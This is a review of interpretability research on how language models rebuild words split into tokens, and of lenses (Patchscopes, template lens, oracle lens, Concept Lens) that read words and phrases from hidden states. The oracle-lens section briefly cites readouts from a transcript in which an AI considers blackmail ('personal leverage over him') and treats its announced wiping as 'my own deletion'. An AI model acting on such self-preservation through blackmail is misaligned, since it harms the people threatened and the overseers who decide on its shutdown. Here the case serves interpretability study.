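To find out whether the state at the last fragment represents a word, researchers need methods that don't depend on the next token. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama-2-7B treats real words differently from meaningless strings. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made an equal number of nonwords by shuffling the tokens. Each token kept its usual place in a word, so "ing" still came at the end.

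They recorded the state at the last fragment of each item and used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new item the most common label among the four training items with the closest states. Accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89 percent at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. The real words that the classifier labelled as nonwords were often rare, such as "Unitarianism", and the nonwords that it labelled as real tended to resemble real words, such as "nonwith".

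To check whether the classifier was only detecting tokens that often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues applied it to the second-to-last fragment of words with at least three tokens. These fragments also occur together often, but accuracy reached only 61 percent, so most of the difference between words and nonwords appears only once the word is complete. Accuracy may be lower there partly because the model has seen only one unusual pair of neighbouring tokens in a three-token nonword, whereas by the last fragment it has seen two. Testing two-token words separately would show how much this matters, because their last fragment also completes only one pair.

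Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that the model recognises a string as a word, not that the state encodes which word it is.

### Two matrices, two questions

To find out which word a state represents, Kaplan and colleagues compared it with the rows of the input embedding matrix instead of W_U. In Llama-2-7B, unlike in GPT-2, the two matrices are separate.

The choice can reverse the readout. Suppose a model reads "cats" as two pieces, "ca" and "ts", and its state at "ts" is (2, 1). Its vocabulary also contains "are", which often follows "cats".

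| Matrix | Row for "cats" | Row for "are" | Logits of "cats", "are" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 4, 2 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| W_U | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0) | 1, 3 | 0.12, 0.88 |

The embedding matrix identifies the word the model has read, while W_U gives the model's prediction for the next word. Kaplan and colleagues still call their method the logit lens, but their success rates don't measure how often the ordinary logit lens would show the word. In a model that uses one matrix for both, "cats" at the top of a readout could mean that the model has just read the word or that it is about to write it.

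### Matching the last fragment to the whole word

The comparison works only for words that have an embedding row, so Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words and split them into two to five pieces. They gave the model each split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in a Wikipedia article. They counted a success when the original word's row was the closest in the vocabulary to the state at the last piece.

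In a second version, they added a typo, which also forces the tokenizer to split the word. For example, "development" without its "p" becomes "de", "vel" and "oment".

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding row. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last fragment's state into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and checked whether it wrote the original word. This method is called Patchscopes. The results for Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, were:

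| Words | Test | Best layers | Success there | Success at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split artificially | Closest embedding row | 15 | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | Closest embedding row | About 15 | About 40% | 66% |
| Words the tokenizer always splits | Model repeats the word | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar trends. The last column has the highest rates because a word counts if it succeeds at any layer. Anyone who must choose a layer in advance should expect the lower rates.

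In the first two tests, the match gets worse after the middle layers. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the state then shifts towards predicting the next token. If so, the current word is easiest to identify in earlier layers than those where the logit lens usually works best.

The best layers in the repetition test can't be compared directly with those in the matching tests. Matching requires the state to resemble a particular row, while repetition requires the model to be able to use the state as input at the bottom of the network. States from early layers may simply be better suited to that.

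When a word has three fragments, the model can also form part of the word before the whole. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used the same repetition method on "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the first layer's state at "ay", and the full name from the fifth layer's state at "la". They found such partial words in several languages, from English to Gujarati. "Harvard" has no such intermediate stage because it has only two fragments, and the first, " Har", is already a token.

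### Fragments that become unreadable

As the last fragment's state comes to represent the word, information about the fragments becomes harder to find. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on states from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Like the lens, each probe multiplies a state by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, but its matrix is trained to identify a particular nearby token, such as the current or previous one. At "vard", the current-token probe should return "vard" and the previous-token probe should return " Har".

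They tested the probes on factual prompts about subjects like "Star Wars", using only prompts that the model answered correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b). At the last token of a subject's name, the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers, but it did not fall this way at other tokens. The same pattern, which Feucht and colleagues call erasure, appeared at the last token of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles. When a subject was a single token, the probes still identified the token before it almost every time.

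Feucht and colleagues argue that seeing too few names during training does not explain why the probes failed for Llama-2-7b. The drop was much weaker for the first and middle tokens of names, and the sequences in names were about as rare in the training text as other test sequences.

"Erasure" overstates the results. Kaplan and colleagues found that the same model can often repeat a whole word from a single state at layers 5 to 7. To write " Har" and "vard" again, it must recover both fragments from that state. The information is therefore still there in those cases, though a general linear probe may no longer be able to read it.

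Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into a score for deciding which sequences the model treats as units:

score = [drop(last token, 0) + sum of ± drop(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

In this formula, n is the number of tokens in the sequence, t runs over their positions, and i is −1 or −2. The term drop(t, i) is the fall, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. The formula adds this drop if that token is inside the sequence and subtracts it if the token is outside. The separate first term measures how far the last token's state stops identifying that token.

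For " Har" and "vard", n is 2, so there are five drops. The score adds the drops for "vard" and " Har", both as read from "vard". It subtracts the drops for " at" as read from both positions and for " studied" as read from " Har". The subtractions keep parts of words from scoring too well. In "Calgary", split into " Cal", "g" and "ary", the state at "g" also loses " Cal", and subtracting that drop lowers the score for "g" and "ary" as a unit.

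An algorithm then divides each document into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap. Feucht and colleagues averaged the scores of multi-token sequences that appeared more than once in 500 Wikipedia articles. They checked the resulting list against the articles' multi-token words and names.

| | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences found | About 1,800 | About 900 |
| Share that are multi-token words or names | 44.9% | 5% |
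| Share of the articles' multi-token words recovered | 1.6% | About 0.1% |

The recovery rates are low partly because a word that occurs only once can't enter the list. But many sequences on the list are not plausible units. The list for Llama-2-7b includes "North Dakota" and "Kuwait", but also "enn State" and "the Park". The list for Llama-3-8b includes "gold medalists" and "its population was".

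Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8b treats longer phrases as units because its tokenizer, with four times as many tokens, already stores more words whole. This could explain why it treats "gold medalists" as a unit, but not "its population was", which means no more than its separate words do. They acknowledge that there is no reference list of what a model really treats as a unit. The average drop at the ends of words is clear in both models, but the score is a poor way to decide whether a model knows a particular word.

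### How attention and MLPs combine the fragments

The state at "vard" can represent Harvard only if attention brings in information from " Har". Kaplan and colleagues measured attention from the second fragment to the first in 5,571 two-token words in Llama-2-7B, and compared it with attention from single-token words to the token before them. Attention between fragments was much higher in layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, and lower from layer 3 to layer 17. The model thus seems to collect the earlier fragment's information quickly and then attend little to that position.

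Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found a likely reason by examining the weights of GPT-2's smallest version, without running it on particular prompts. They split the first layer's attention scores into parts that depend on which tokens are present and parts that depend on their positions. When the current token is "iens", two heads give " sap" the highest token score in the vocabulary, which forms "sapiens". One of those heads gives "Al" the second-highest score, which forms "Aliens". The same head links " Jackson" to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

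The position parts favour nearby tokens, so a fragment attends most to a likely partner just before it. But these scores largely follow how often two tokens occur side by side, and tokens that often do so don't always form a word. Kamoda and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't explain how the model avoids merging a complete word with its neighbour.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* tests what causes a model to rebuild a split word by comparing successful and unsuccessful cases. It measures success by the cosine similarity between the state at the split word's last fragment and the intact word's state at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or". Both words end in the same fragment, so only information from the first fragment can explain the difference.

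Copying layer 1's attention output from the successful run to the failed one moved the final state towards the successful word ("poor" in this example). Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53 percent of the gap between the failed and successful runs. For pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying layer 1's MLP output closed 53 percent. So in this layer, attention brings in the first fragment and the MLP combines it with the last.

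For two-token splits, copying the full state after layer 2 closed 80 percent of the gap. Six-token splits needed the state after layer 6. The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, but models with learned position vectors, like GPT-2, took 5 to 10 layers, while most of the others took 1 to 5.

Layer 2 is much earlier than layer 15, where Kaplan and colleagues found the best match with the embedding matrix. The two results are compatible because an early state can contain what later layers need to reconstruct a word, even if the word's embedding row isn't yet the closest one. So a word's fragments may already have been combined even when the word is missing from an early readout.

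### Stored words or computed ones

Kaplan and colleagues think the model stores words in its MLPs and retrieves them once attention has gathered the fragments. For 70 percent of words with typos, the output of at least one MLP matched the original word's embedding. These matches generally appeared a few layers earlier than matches with the hidden state.

To test whether the matching outputs matter, an experiment split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted every MLP output that matched the whole word. The share of words that could be identified from the state fell from 85 to 18 percent, while deleting the same number of random outputs had almost no effect. The test is somewhat circular, because it used the same kind of match to choose the outputs and to measure the result.

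A test on capital cities avoids this problem because it measures the model's answers. With country names split in two, Llama-2-7B named the right capital 88 percent of the time. Deleting random MLP outputs reduced its accuracy to 74 percent, and deleting those that matched the country's name reduced it to 41 percent. The model therefore relies on the matching outputs. The test doesn't show whether they come from a stored entry for the country or from a more general way of combining fragments.

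*Inside the LLM Word Factory* argues against retrieval. Its evidence comes from multiplying the output of layer 1's MLP by factors from 0 to 4. The state's similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, then declined. The paper concludes from the lack of any jump that the model doesn't look up separate entries. That doesn't follow, because multiplying a stored vector by a growing factor would also change the state smoothly. A more informative test would vary the MLP's input gradually and check whether its output jumps from one word to another.

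The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, in which the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may store the word in more than one layer.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

If a state from the middle of the network represents a whole word, that state should be enough to make a new token. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B. For each multi-token word, they took the state from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word, and they left out words that it could not repeat from any layer's state. They converted each state into an embedding row and a row of W_U using two maps fitted on existing tokens. They then trained two small correction matrices on 20 million tokens and left the rest of the model unchanged.

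For comparison, they made new rows by averaging the rows of a word's fragments. The table gives the share of tokens each version predicted correctly.

| Text | Original model | Averaged fragments | Rows made from states | Words added, of those tried | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% | 10,100 of 14,100 | 10.5% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% | 5,400 of 9,500 | 13.5% |
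| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% | 700 of 4,400 | 14.5% |

The model could use shorter sequences with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The new tokens worked less well as predictions. When the next word in English Wikipedia was one of the added words, the original model correctly predicted its first fragment 32.2 percent of the time. The extended model predicted the new token 17.1 percent of the time, and either the new token or the first fragment 28.4 percent of the time. In Arabic, the extended model predicted the new token 40.2 percent of the time, close to the original model's 41.3 percent for the first fragment.

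Mehta and colleagues tested the method in 14 languages, mainly with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. It worked better than the alternatives for most languages written in non-Latin scripts, but averaging the fragments' rows worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet. The method did poorly on languages that the model doesn't officially support, so its success seems to depend on how well the model already represents words in the language.

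### How strong the case for an inner lexicon is

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that models have an "inner lexicon" of words beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. Their results are good evidence that the state at a word's last fragment usually identifies the word, and that the model can use this state in place of the fragments. It is less certain that the model has stored each word as a unit.

The failures suggest that the model relies on stored words rather than a general process of combining fragments. Llama-2-7B couldn't repeat 22.6 percent of multi-token words from any layer's state, and it failed on most of the Arabic words tried. If it could combine any fragments equally well, we wouldn't expect such large differences between languages. But a general process could also be less accurate in languages the model was trained on less.

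"Layla" shows why repetition alone is weak evidence that the model has stored a word. If the model can repeat "Lay" partway through reading "Layla", the state it repeats from may only record the letters or fragments read so far. Mehta and colleagues interpret partial words as evidence that the lexicon is compositional, not a list that either contains a word or doesn't. Running the repetition test on the shuffled nonwords would help. If the model could repeat "nonwith" from a single state as reliably as a real word, its ability to repeat "Harvard" would be weak evidence of a stored entry.

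Work on text split into single characters supports the idea that models rebuild words, though the results depend a lot on the model. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split this way. At each character, they took the five tokens that scored highest under the input embedding matrix, then counted how many of the question's normal tokens appeared anywhere in these sets.

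| Model | Normal tokens recovered at the best layer | Change in accuracy on easy science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | −35.8 points |

Qwen lost the least accuracy even though the readout recovered the fewest of its tokens. Either Qwen rebuilds words in a form that the embedding matrix doesn't capture, or it can answer many questions without rebuilding every word. But among models of the same family, Yang and colleagues found that stronger recovery in early layers went with smaller losses.

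They also removed each normal token's direction from the states at its characters. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from the early layers onward, but hardly at all when they started in late layers. This suggests that the models use the rebuilt words early. However, they removed rows of W_U, but had identified the words with the input embedding matrix. The two matrices are separate in Qwen2.5-7B, so they may not have removed exactly what they had identified.

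Like *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, this study shows only how a model gets from unfamiliar pieces to a token it already has. If the tokenizer always splits a name like "Harvard", the evidence that the model rebuilds it comes mainly from probes, repetition and the new vocabulary entries.

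## Methods for reading whole words and phrases

Patchscopes turns a state into text by letting a model continue from it. Kaplan and colleagues used it in their repetition test, in which Llama-2-7B often wrote out a whole word from a single state. Three methods from 2026, the template lens, the oracle lens and Concept Lens, instead compute a vector for a whole word or phrase and measure how well it fits the state.

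### Inserting a state into another prompt

Patchscopes uses two prompts. The source prompt is the text under study, such as "She studied at Harvard". The target prompt is a request for the information we want, with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about x". We run the model on the source prompt and record the state at one layer and position, here the token "vard". Then we run the model on the target prompt, replace the state at x with the recorded one, run the remaining layers and let the model generate text. If the text describes a university in Massachusetts, the recorded state contained enough information to identify Harvard, because the second run receives nothing else from the source prompt.

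*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) treats the logit lens as a special case of inserting a state into a model's computation. The logit lens inserts the state at the end, where only the final normalisation and W_U remain. Inserting it earlier lets further layers process it. In one version, the target prompt lists random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, so that the model tends to repeat whatever is at the placeholder. From layer 10 onward, this version matched the model's own next-token prediction better than the logit lens did in all four models tested. It also did better than a map fitted in much the same way as the tuned lens.

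Other target prompts produce descriptions. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions from successive layers were about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander himself. This fits the evidence that early layers gradually collect information from a name's earlier tokens. A larger model can also describe a smaller one's states. For example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Vicuna 13B to read Vicuna 7B.

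The method needs no training when one model runs both prompts, but its output can contain more than the state did. Suppose we insert the state for "France" at the position of x in "The capital of x is" and the model writes "Paris". The state may encode Paris, or it may encode only France, with the later layers supplying the capital. The same doubt arose when the R-lens listed "Japan" for "sushi" at layer 2. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later layers can decode the information from the state, not that the state stores all of it.

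### Purple broccoli

A model's description of an inserted state also depends on which words usually go together in the training text. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the state for "broccoli" from prompts that describe a broccoli as purple, then inserted it into the question "The color of x is green or purple?" The models could still answer "green".

To measure the effect, the researchers counted how often nouns and colours occur together in a large text collection that imitates Llama's training data. The source prompt always used a noun's second most frequent colour, and the target prompt offered that colour and the most frequent one. Answers matched the source prompt less often for nouns where the model strongly favours the most frequent colour than for nouns where it has no clear preference. The drop averaged 18.84 percent and ranged from 11.84 to 28.47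 percent.

Some of this drop may come from the states rather than from how Patchscopes decodes them. If a model's training text mostly describes broccoli as green, the model may encode "purple" more weakly at "broccoli" than at "car". Comparing how well a probe predicts the colour from the two groups of states would help separate these causes.

Gong and colleagues propose a correction called BALOR. It runs the target prompt twice, once with the inserted state and once with the ordinary word "broccoli" at the placeholder. The second run shows which answer the model prefers without the source prompt. BALOR then combines the logits, with a setting α for the strength of the correction:

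corrected logit = (1 + α) × (logit with the inserted state) − α × (logit with the ordinary word)

Suppose the inserted state gives "green" a logit of 3 and "purple" 2, while the ordinary word gives them 3 and 0. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 3 for "green" and 4 for "purple", so the answer changes to "purple". The correction improved results by up to 33 percent (relative). But if the state encodes no colour, both runs may give the same logits. The formula then leaves them unchanged, and the answer is still "green", as it would be for a state that does encode green.

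### Patchscopes as a check on the logit lens

Patchscopes can add content, so its disagreements with the logit lens are hard to interpret. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer while writing out its reasoning. At the end of each reasoning step, they recorded the probability that the lens gave to the correct answer's token. When they checked the lens against Patchscopes, the two methods agreed on 75.6 percent of steps at middle depth and 74.7 percent at the final layer. Nearly all the disagreements were steps where only Patchscopes found the answer. Only the lens found it in 0.0 percent of steps at middle depth and 1.5 percent at the final layer.

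Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, since it rarely finds an answer that Patchscopes doesn't. That is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily mean the lens missed the answer in the quarter of steps where only Patchscopes found it. At the final layer, the lens gives the model's next-token prediction, so if only Patchscopes finds the answer there, the model wasn't about to output it. The state may encode the answer for later use, or the extra layers in the second run may have computed it. The comparison also covers only single answer tokens, so it doesn't measure how well Patchscopes reads phrases.

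### The template lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a lens with one direction per word, however many tokens the word has. They started with about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it, without using it. They told Claude to vary the topic and style. A passage for "Harvard" might end with "She left for Cambridge, Massachusetts, to study law at".

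They then ran the model on the passages and averaged its states at the last position, separately for each word and layer. From each word's average they subtracted the mean over all words, which removes what the passages have in common. Finally, they whitened the result, which means that they multiplied it by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state for word w, μ is the average over all words, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the states vary together. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable.

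Whitening gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot regardless of the word. Suppose a state has two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and that the average state for "Harvard" differs from the overall mean by (5, 2). The difference of 5 is small for a number that typically varies by 10, but the difference of 2 is large for a number that typically varies by 1. Dividing by the variances, 100 and 1, gives (0.05, 2), so the "Harvard" direction depends almost entirely on the second number.

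The template lens reads a state by multiplying it with each word's vector and ranking the words by the result. It showed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" where the J-lens showed only fragments such as "black" and "phot". Its vectors also made the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven exchanges work, and its success rate held up on longer words.

The template lens has some connection to the J-lens. If states followed a Gaussian distribution, the template for a word would point in the same direction as the average gradient of the probability of saying that word. Yan and colleagues applied a closely related result to the J-lens, and real states aren't Gaussian here either. The probability of a word also depends on more than one state, because later layers can draw on earlier positions. Gurnee and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation.

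The template lens sometimes behaves like the tuned lens and shows the eventual answer in early layers, skipping the intermediate concept. The template for "red" comes from states in which the model is about to output "red", so the template can respond to early signs that a colour is coming. Topics may cause a similar error, because most passages leading up to "Harvard" probably concern universities and its template may partly represent universities in general.

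The template lens is also less reliable at the output. When the next word in a transcript was on the list, it appeared in the top ten of the final layer's readout only 67 percent of the time. A few words ranked highly on many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, so Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the list. The main limitation is the list. The lens can't show a word that isn't on it, and adding each word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

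### The oracle lens

There are too many possible four-token phrases to list, so the oracle lens uses a trained model, the oracle, to propose phrases for each state. A second trained model, the reconstructor, turns any phrase into a vector like those of the template lens.

Building the oracle lens takes four stages. The researchers first train the reconstructor on template vectors. They then use it to build a dictionary of phrase vectors, and break recorded states down into combinations of those vectors. Next, they train the oracle on these decompositions to write suitable phrases for a given state. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the oracle when the vectors for its phrases add up to a good approximation of the state.

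Reading a state involves the same check. The oracle writes, for example, ten phrases of four tokens each, and the reconstructor turns them into vectors. A fitting procedure then finds the nonnegative weights that bring the weighted sum of these vectors closest to the state. On held-out text from Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31 percent of the whitened variance of the states. Because this measure uses squared lengths, the unexplained remainder is still about 83 percent as long as the original vector. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the oracle lens extracts only what the model could readily put into words. Part of the remainder may also be content that the oracle missed.

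The phrases can be much more specific than single tokens. On the blackmail transcript, they included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". On a program with a bug, they included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. At most positions the phrases read like continuations of the text, but at punctuation and line ends they are often comments on it. At the timestamp of the email announcing that the AI system will be wiped, a readout of longer phrases contained "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let Haiku continue from such positions, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

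A model trained to write phrases about a state may produce claims that the state doesn't support. Natural language autoencoders, a related method, train this model and the reconstructor together, so the reconstructor can learn to use false statements. The oracle lens reduces this risk by keeping the reconstructor fixed while the oracle trains.

However, the reconstruction check tests the phrases together, not one by one. If nine phrases fit the state and the tenth is false, the fitting procedure can give the tenth a weight of zero without making the reconstruction worse. Readers therefore need to see the weights as well as the list. The check also works only if the reconstructor distinguishes similar phrases. If "blackmail him" and "warn him about blackmail" had nearly the same vector, both would give about the same reconstruction, so the check could not show which was right. And because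 the reconstructor learns from template vectors, it may also skip to the answer, as those vectors tend to.

### Concept Lens

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, by a team at Tsinghua University, presents Concept Lens. The method proposes words and phrases that an intermediate state might encode, then scores each one against that state. It needs no fixed word list or additional trained models.

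The search begins with the top 100 entries of a J-lens or R-lens readout, some of which may be the first tokens of longer names. The method appends the words "it will think a concept:" and one of these tokens to the original text, and the model under study completes the phrase. It might complete "Har" as "Harvard" or "Harry Potter", for example. A candidate can have at most four tokens, and the method keeps at most 25 per layer.

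Each candidate then needs a vector. Adding up the directions of its tokens would give "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. Concept Lens instead puts the candidate into a carrier prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It takes the states from the sentence about France, where attention can still bring in information about the candidate. It subtracts the usual state at each position and forms a weighted average of what remains:

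v_C = sum over positions t of α_t × (h_t(C) − μ_t)

Here h_t(C) is the state at position t when the carrier prompt contains candidate C, μ_t is the average state at that position for other concepts, and α_t is the weight. Only the candidate changes between carrier prompts, so the weighted average should mostly represent the candidate. The team set the weights using 300 single-token words, giving more weight to positions where the vectors left after subtracting μ_t best matched the words' J-lens directions.

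The carrier states come from one fixed layer, which may differ from the layer we want to read. The method therefore looks for a vector at the second layer that has nearly the same J-lens output, then computes

score(C) = m × unit(norm(J_l · v_C)) · norm(J_l · h_l)

The function unit(·) rescales a vector to length 1, and m is the median length of the rows of W_U. The readout scores single tokens the same way, using their rows of W_U in place of the candidate's vector, so it can rank "black" and "black hole" in one list.

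In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is a black hole. At layer 24, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, and Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first. The model's fluency in completing a phrase affects which candidates enter Concept Lens's list, but not their scores. Patchscopes instead uses the text the model generates as the readout.

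### "air" plus "port"

To test the vectors, the team took 500 words that all five models in the study store as single tokens, so each word has its own J-lens direction. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and used the carrier prompt to derive a vector from the pieces. They counted a success if this vector was closer to the original word's J-lens direction than to any of the other 499.

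The carrier vectors succeeded for 98.0 to 99.8 percent of the words, depending on the model. The first fragment's direction, or the average of the two fragments' directions, succeeded for at most 66.8 percent.

A vector can identify a word without closely matching the word's direction. In a related test on three models, the word ranked among the top ten in the whole vocabulary more than 99 percent of the time, but the median cosine was only about 0.34 to 0.45. Like the earlier tests on artificially split words, this one can't include names that the tokenizer always splits.

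Another experiment, closer to the problem of telling "Harvard" from "Harry", used 37 pairs of longer concepts that start with the same token, with a prompt for each concept. A pair counted as correct only if each prompt's state gave that prompt's concept the higher score. Concept Lens got 19 to 26 pairs right, depending on the model, while random guessing would get about nine. The first token's direction gets none right, because it gives both concepts the same score. The carrier vectors therefore contain information about the rest of the name, but they are much less reliable here than the result for "airport" might suggest.

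### 2,400 prompts with an unnamed concept

For the main test, the team assembled 2,400 clozes, sentences with the ending missing. Each describes a concept without naming it, and the missing ending is one of the concept's properties, so the model is supposed to identify the concept before answering. The concepts' names are two to four tokens long in all five models, which have 8 to 70 billion parameters. About a third of the names are single words like "blackmail", and the rest are phrases like "black hole".

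A method succeeded if the intended concept was in the top ten at any layer in a band the team had chosen beforehand. The table gives averages over the five models.

| | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended concept among the candidates or on the word list | 43.5% | 61.7% | 25.7% |
| Intended concept in the top ten | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% |
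| In the top ten when the team supplied it as a candidate | 89.0% | 89.9% | 74.0% |

The template lens scored 21.7 percent overall, mostly because its list contained only a quarter of the intended concepts. The team had built this list with 38,400 entries, three times as many as in the configuration it took as Anthropic's standard. When a concept was on the list, the template lens put it in the top ten 77 to 91 percent of the time.

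When given the intended concept, Concept Lens put it in the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8 percent of prompts with the J-lens and 81.8 to 95.9 percent with the R-lens. The averages are almost the same, so most of the R-lens's advantage in the full test must come from finding more of the right candidates.

### Why candidate search limits the results

Concept Lens can score only the phrases its search generates. The correct first token has to be among the top 100 entries of the readout, and the method uses at most 20 of the tokens ranked 51 to 100 as starting points. The correct completion then has to survive a search that repeatedly discards less probable phrases. The models completed 89.9 percent of the concepts correctly when given the correct first token and the original text, so most failures probably occur because the search lacks that token or discards it early to save computation.

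The team also had the models propose candidates from the text alone, without first tokens from a lens. When the R-lens scored these candidates, the intended concept ranked in the top ten for an average of 47.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 54.5 percent when the R-lens supplied first tokens. On Qwen3.6-27B, the text-only candidates did better (52.8 percent against 40.3). So on these prompts a model can often guess the concept by reading the description. Such guessing is less useful in an audit, where the text may give no hint of what the model is representing.

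One comparison helps show how much information the scoring step gets from the state. The team ranked the candidates that the models had proposed from the text, first by Concept Lens's score and then by the probability the model gave each phrase. On the two largest models, the score put the intended concept in the top ten 88.2 and 90.0 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 and 88.1 percent for probability. The differences were larger on the two smallest models. The score had an advantage because it could use its best layer, while probability had only one attempt. But the test also favoured probability, because it included only concepts that the model had already proposed from the text.

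A stronger test kept the candidates and their vectors fixed but replaced the state with one from a paired prompt about another concept. At one layer per model, the share of intended concepts ranked in the top ten fell from 60.5–87.0 percent to 0.7–10.1 percent. The scores therefore depend on the state, and a supplied phrase doesn't rank highly just because it is plausible.

Even with the right state, the intended concept ranked first among the candidates in only 5 to 13 percent of cases in this test. Someone who doesn't know which concept to look for would usually see another phrase at the top. Some of these top phrases may be synonyms or closely related ideas, but the measurements don't distinguish them from false positives.

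### The intended concept and the computed one

A cloze specifies how a person might work out the answer, but the model may do it differently. It could connect "boundary" and "trap light" directly with "event horizon", because these words often occur together, without representing a black hole on the way. If the readout then lacks "black hole", the test counts this as a failure even though the lens may be right. The Tsinghua team acknowledges this problem, which a better search wouldn't solve.

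The wording of the prompts may affect whether the model forms the concept at all. The team rewrote 1,518 of the clozes in three other ways, keeping the descriptions, concepts and answers the same and ending each prompt with a request to give only the answer. They read these prompts with the J-lens version. The intended concept was in the top ten of Gemma-3-12B's readouts for 43 to 56 percent of the prompts, depending on the wording, but in the top ten of Qwen3-14B's for only 0.3 to 4.2 percent. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* suggests that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the concept under these prompts, but the lens may also have failed to read it.

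Readers can also conclude too much from a phrase that does appear. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a logic problem, one consistent and one contradictory. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but Concept Lens ranked "youngest person" highly for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory one. The team concludes that the model had detected the contradiction. The readouts are good evidence that the two states differ in a way that fits these phrases. They don't show that the model uses the information, especially since its answer didn't change.

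### Exchanging whole concepts

Exchanges test whether a vector influences the model's answer. The team used pairs of cloze prompts about the same property of two different concepts. While the model processed one prompt, they removed that prompt's concept from the states at the last 12 positions and added the other concept at the last few. An exchange succeeded if the answer for the new concept entered the top ten and the original answer left it.

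Concept Lens's vectors succeeded in 15.7 to 59.4 percent of trials, depending on the model and the lens (J-lens or R-lens). Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rates and Qwen3.6-27B the lowest. The template lens succeeded in 1.4 to 9.8 percent of trials, and random directions in at most 1.6 percent. Removing the original concept without adding another often pushed the original answer out of the top ten, but rarely brought in the other answer. This is consistent with the added vector supplying the new concept.

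The template lens did much better in tests by Gurnee and colleagues, but those used Claude and a different way of swapping concepts. The Tsinghua results may therefore reflect the procedure as much as the template vectors. The success criterion is also fairly weak, because an answer ranked tenth would not normally appear in the model's output.

The team supplied both concepts in these trials, so the results are evidence for the vectors but not for the search for candidates. A vector for the new concept might also contain part of its answer. Comparing the depths at which swapping the concept and swapping the answer take effect, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the J-lens, would help rule this out.

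### Choosing among the four methods

The Tsinghua team measured the preparation time for three of the methods on Qwen3.6-27B, in hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. The figures exclude the time needed to fit the J-lens itself. The figure for the oracle lens is an estimate extrapolated from trial runs of a public version.

| | Needed in advance | Preparation | Risk of invented content | Causal checks |
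|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Target prompt and layer | No training if one model runs both prompts | High: later layers and familiar associations can supply the answer | Gives text but no vector for the concept, so an exchange needs another method |
| Template lens | Word list | 20–30 hours, plus $1,500–2,000 for the passages | Can't invent phrases, but may show the answer too early | Exchanges worked on Claude, rarely in the Tsinghua tests |
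| Oracle lens | Phrase length and layer | 2,000–4,000 hours for one layer | Reconstruction limits it, but a false phrase can remain on the list | Phrase vectors make exchanges possible |
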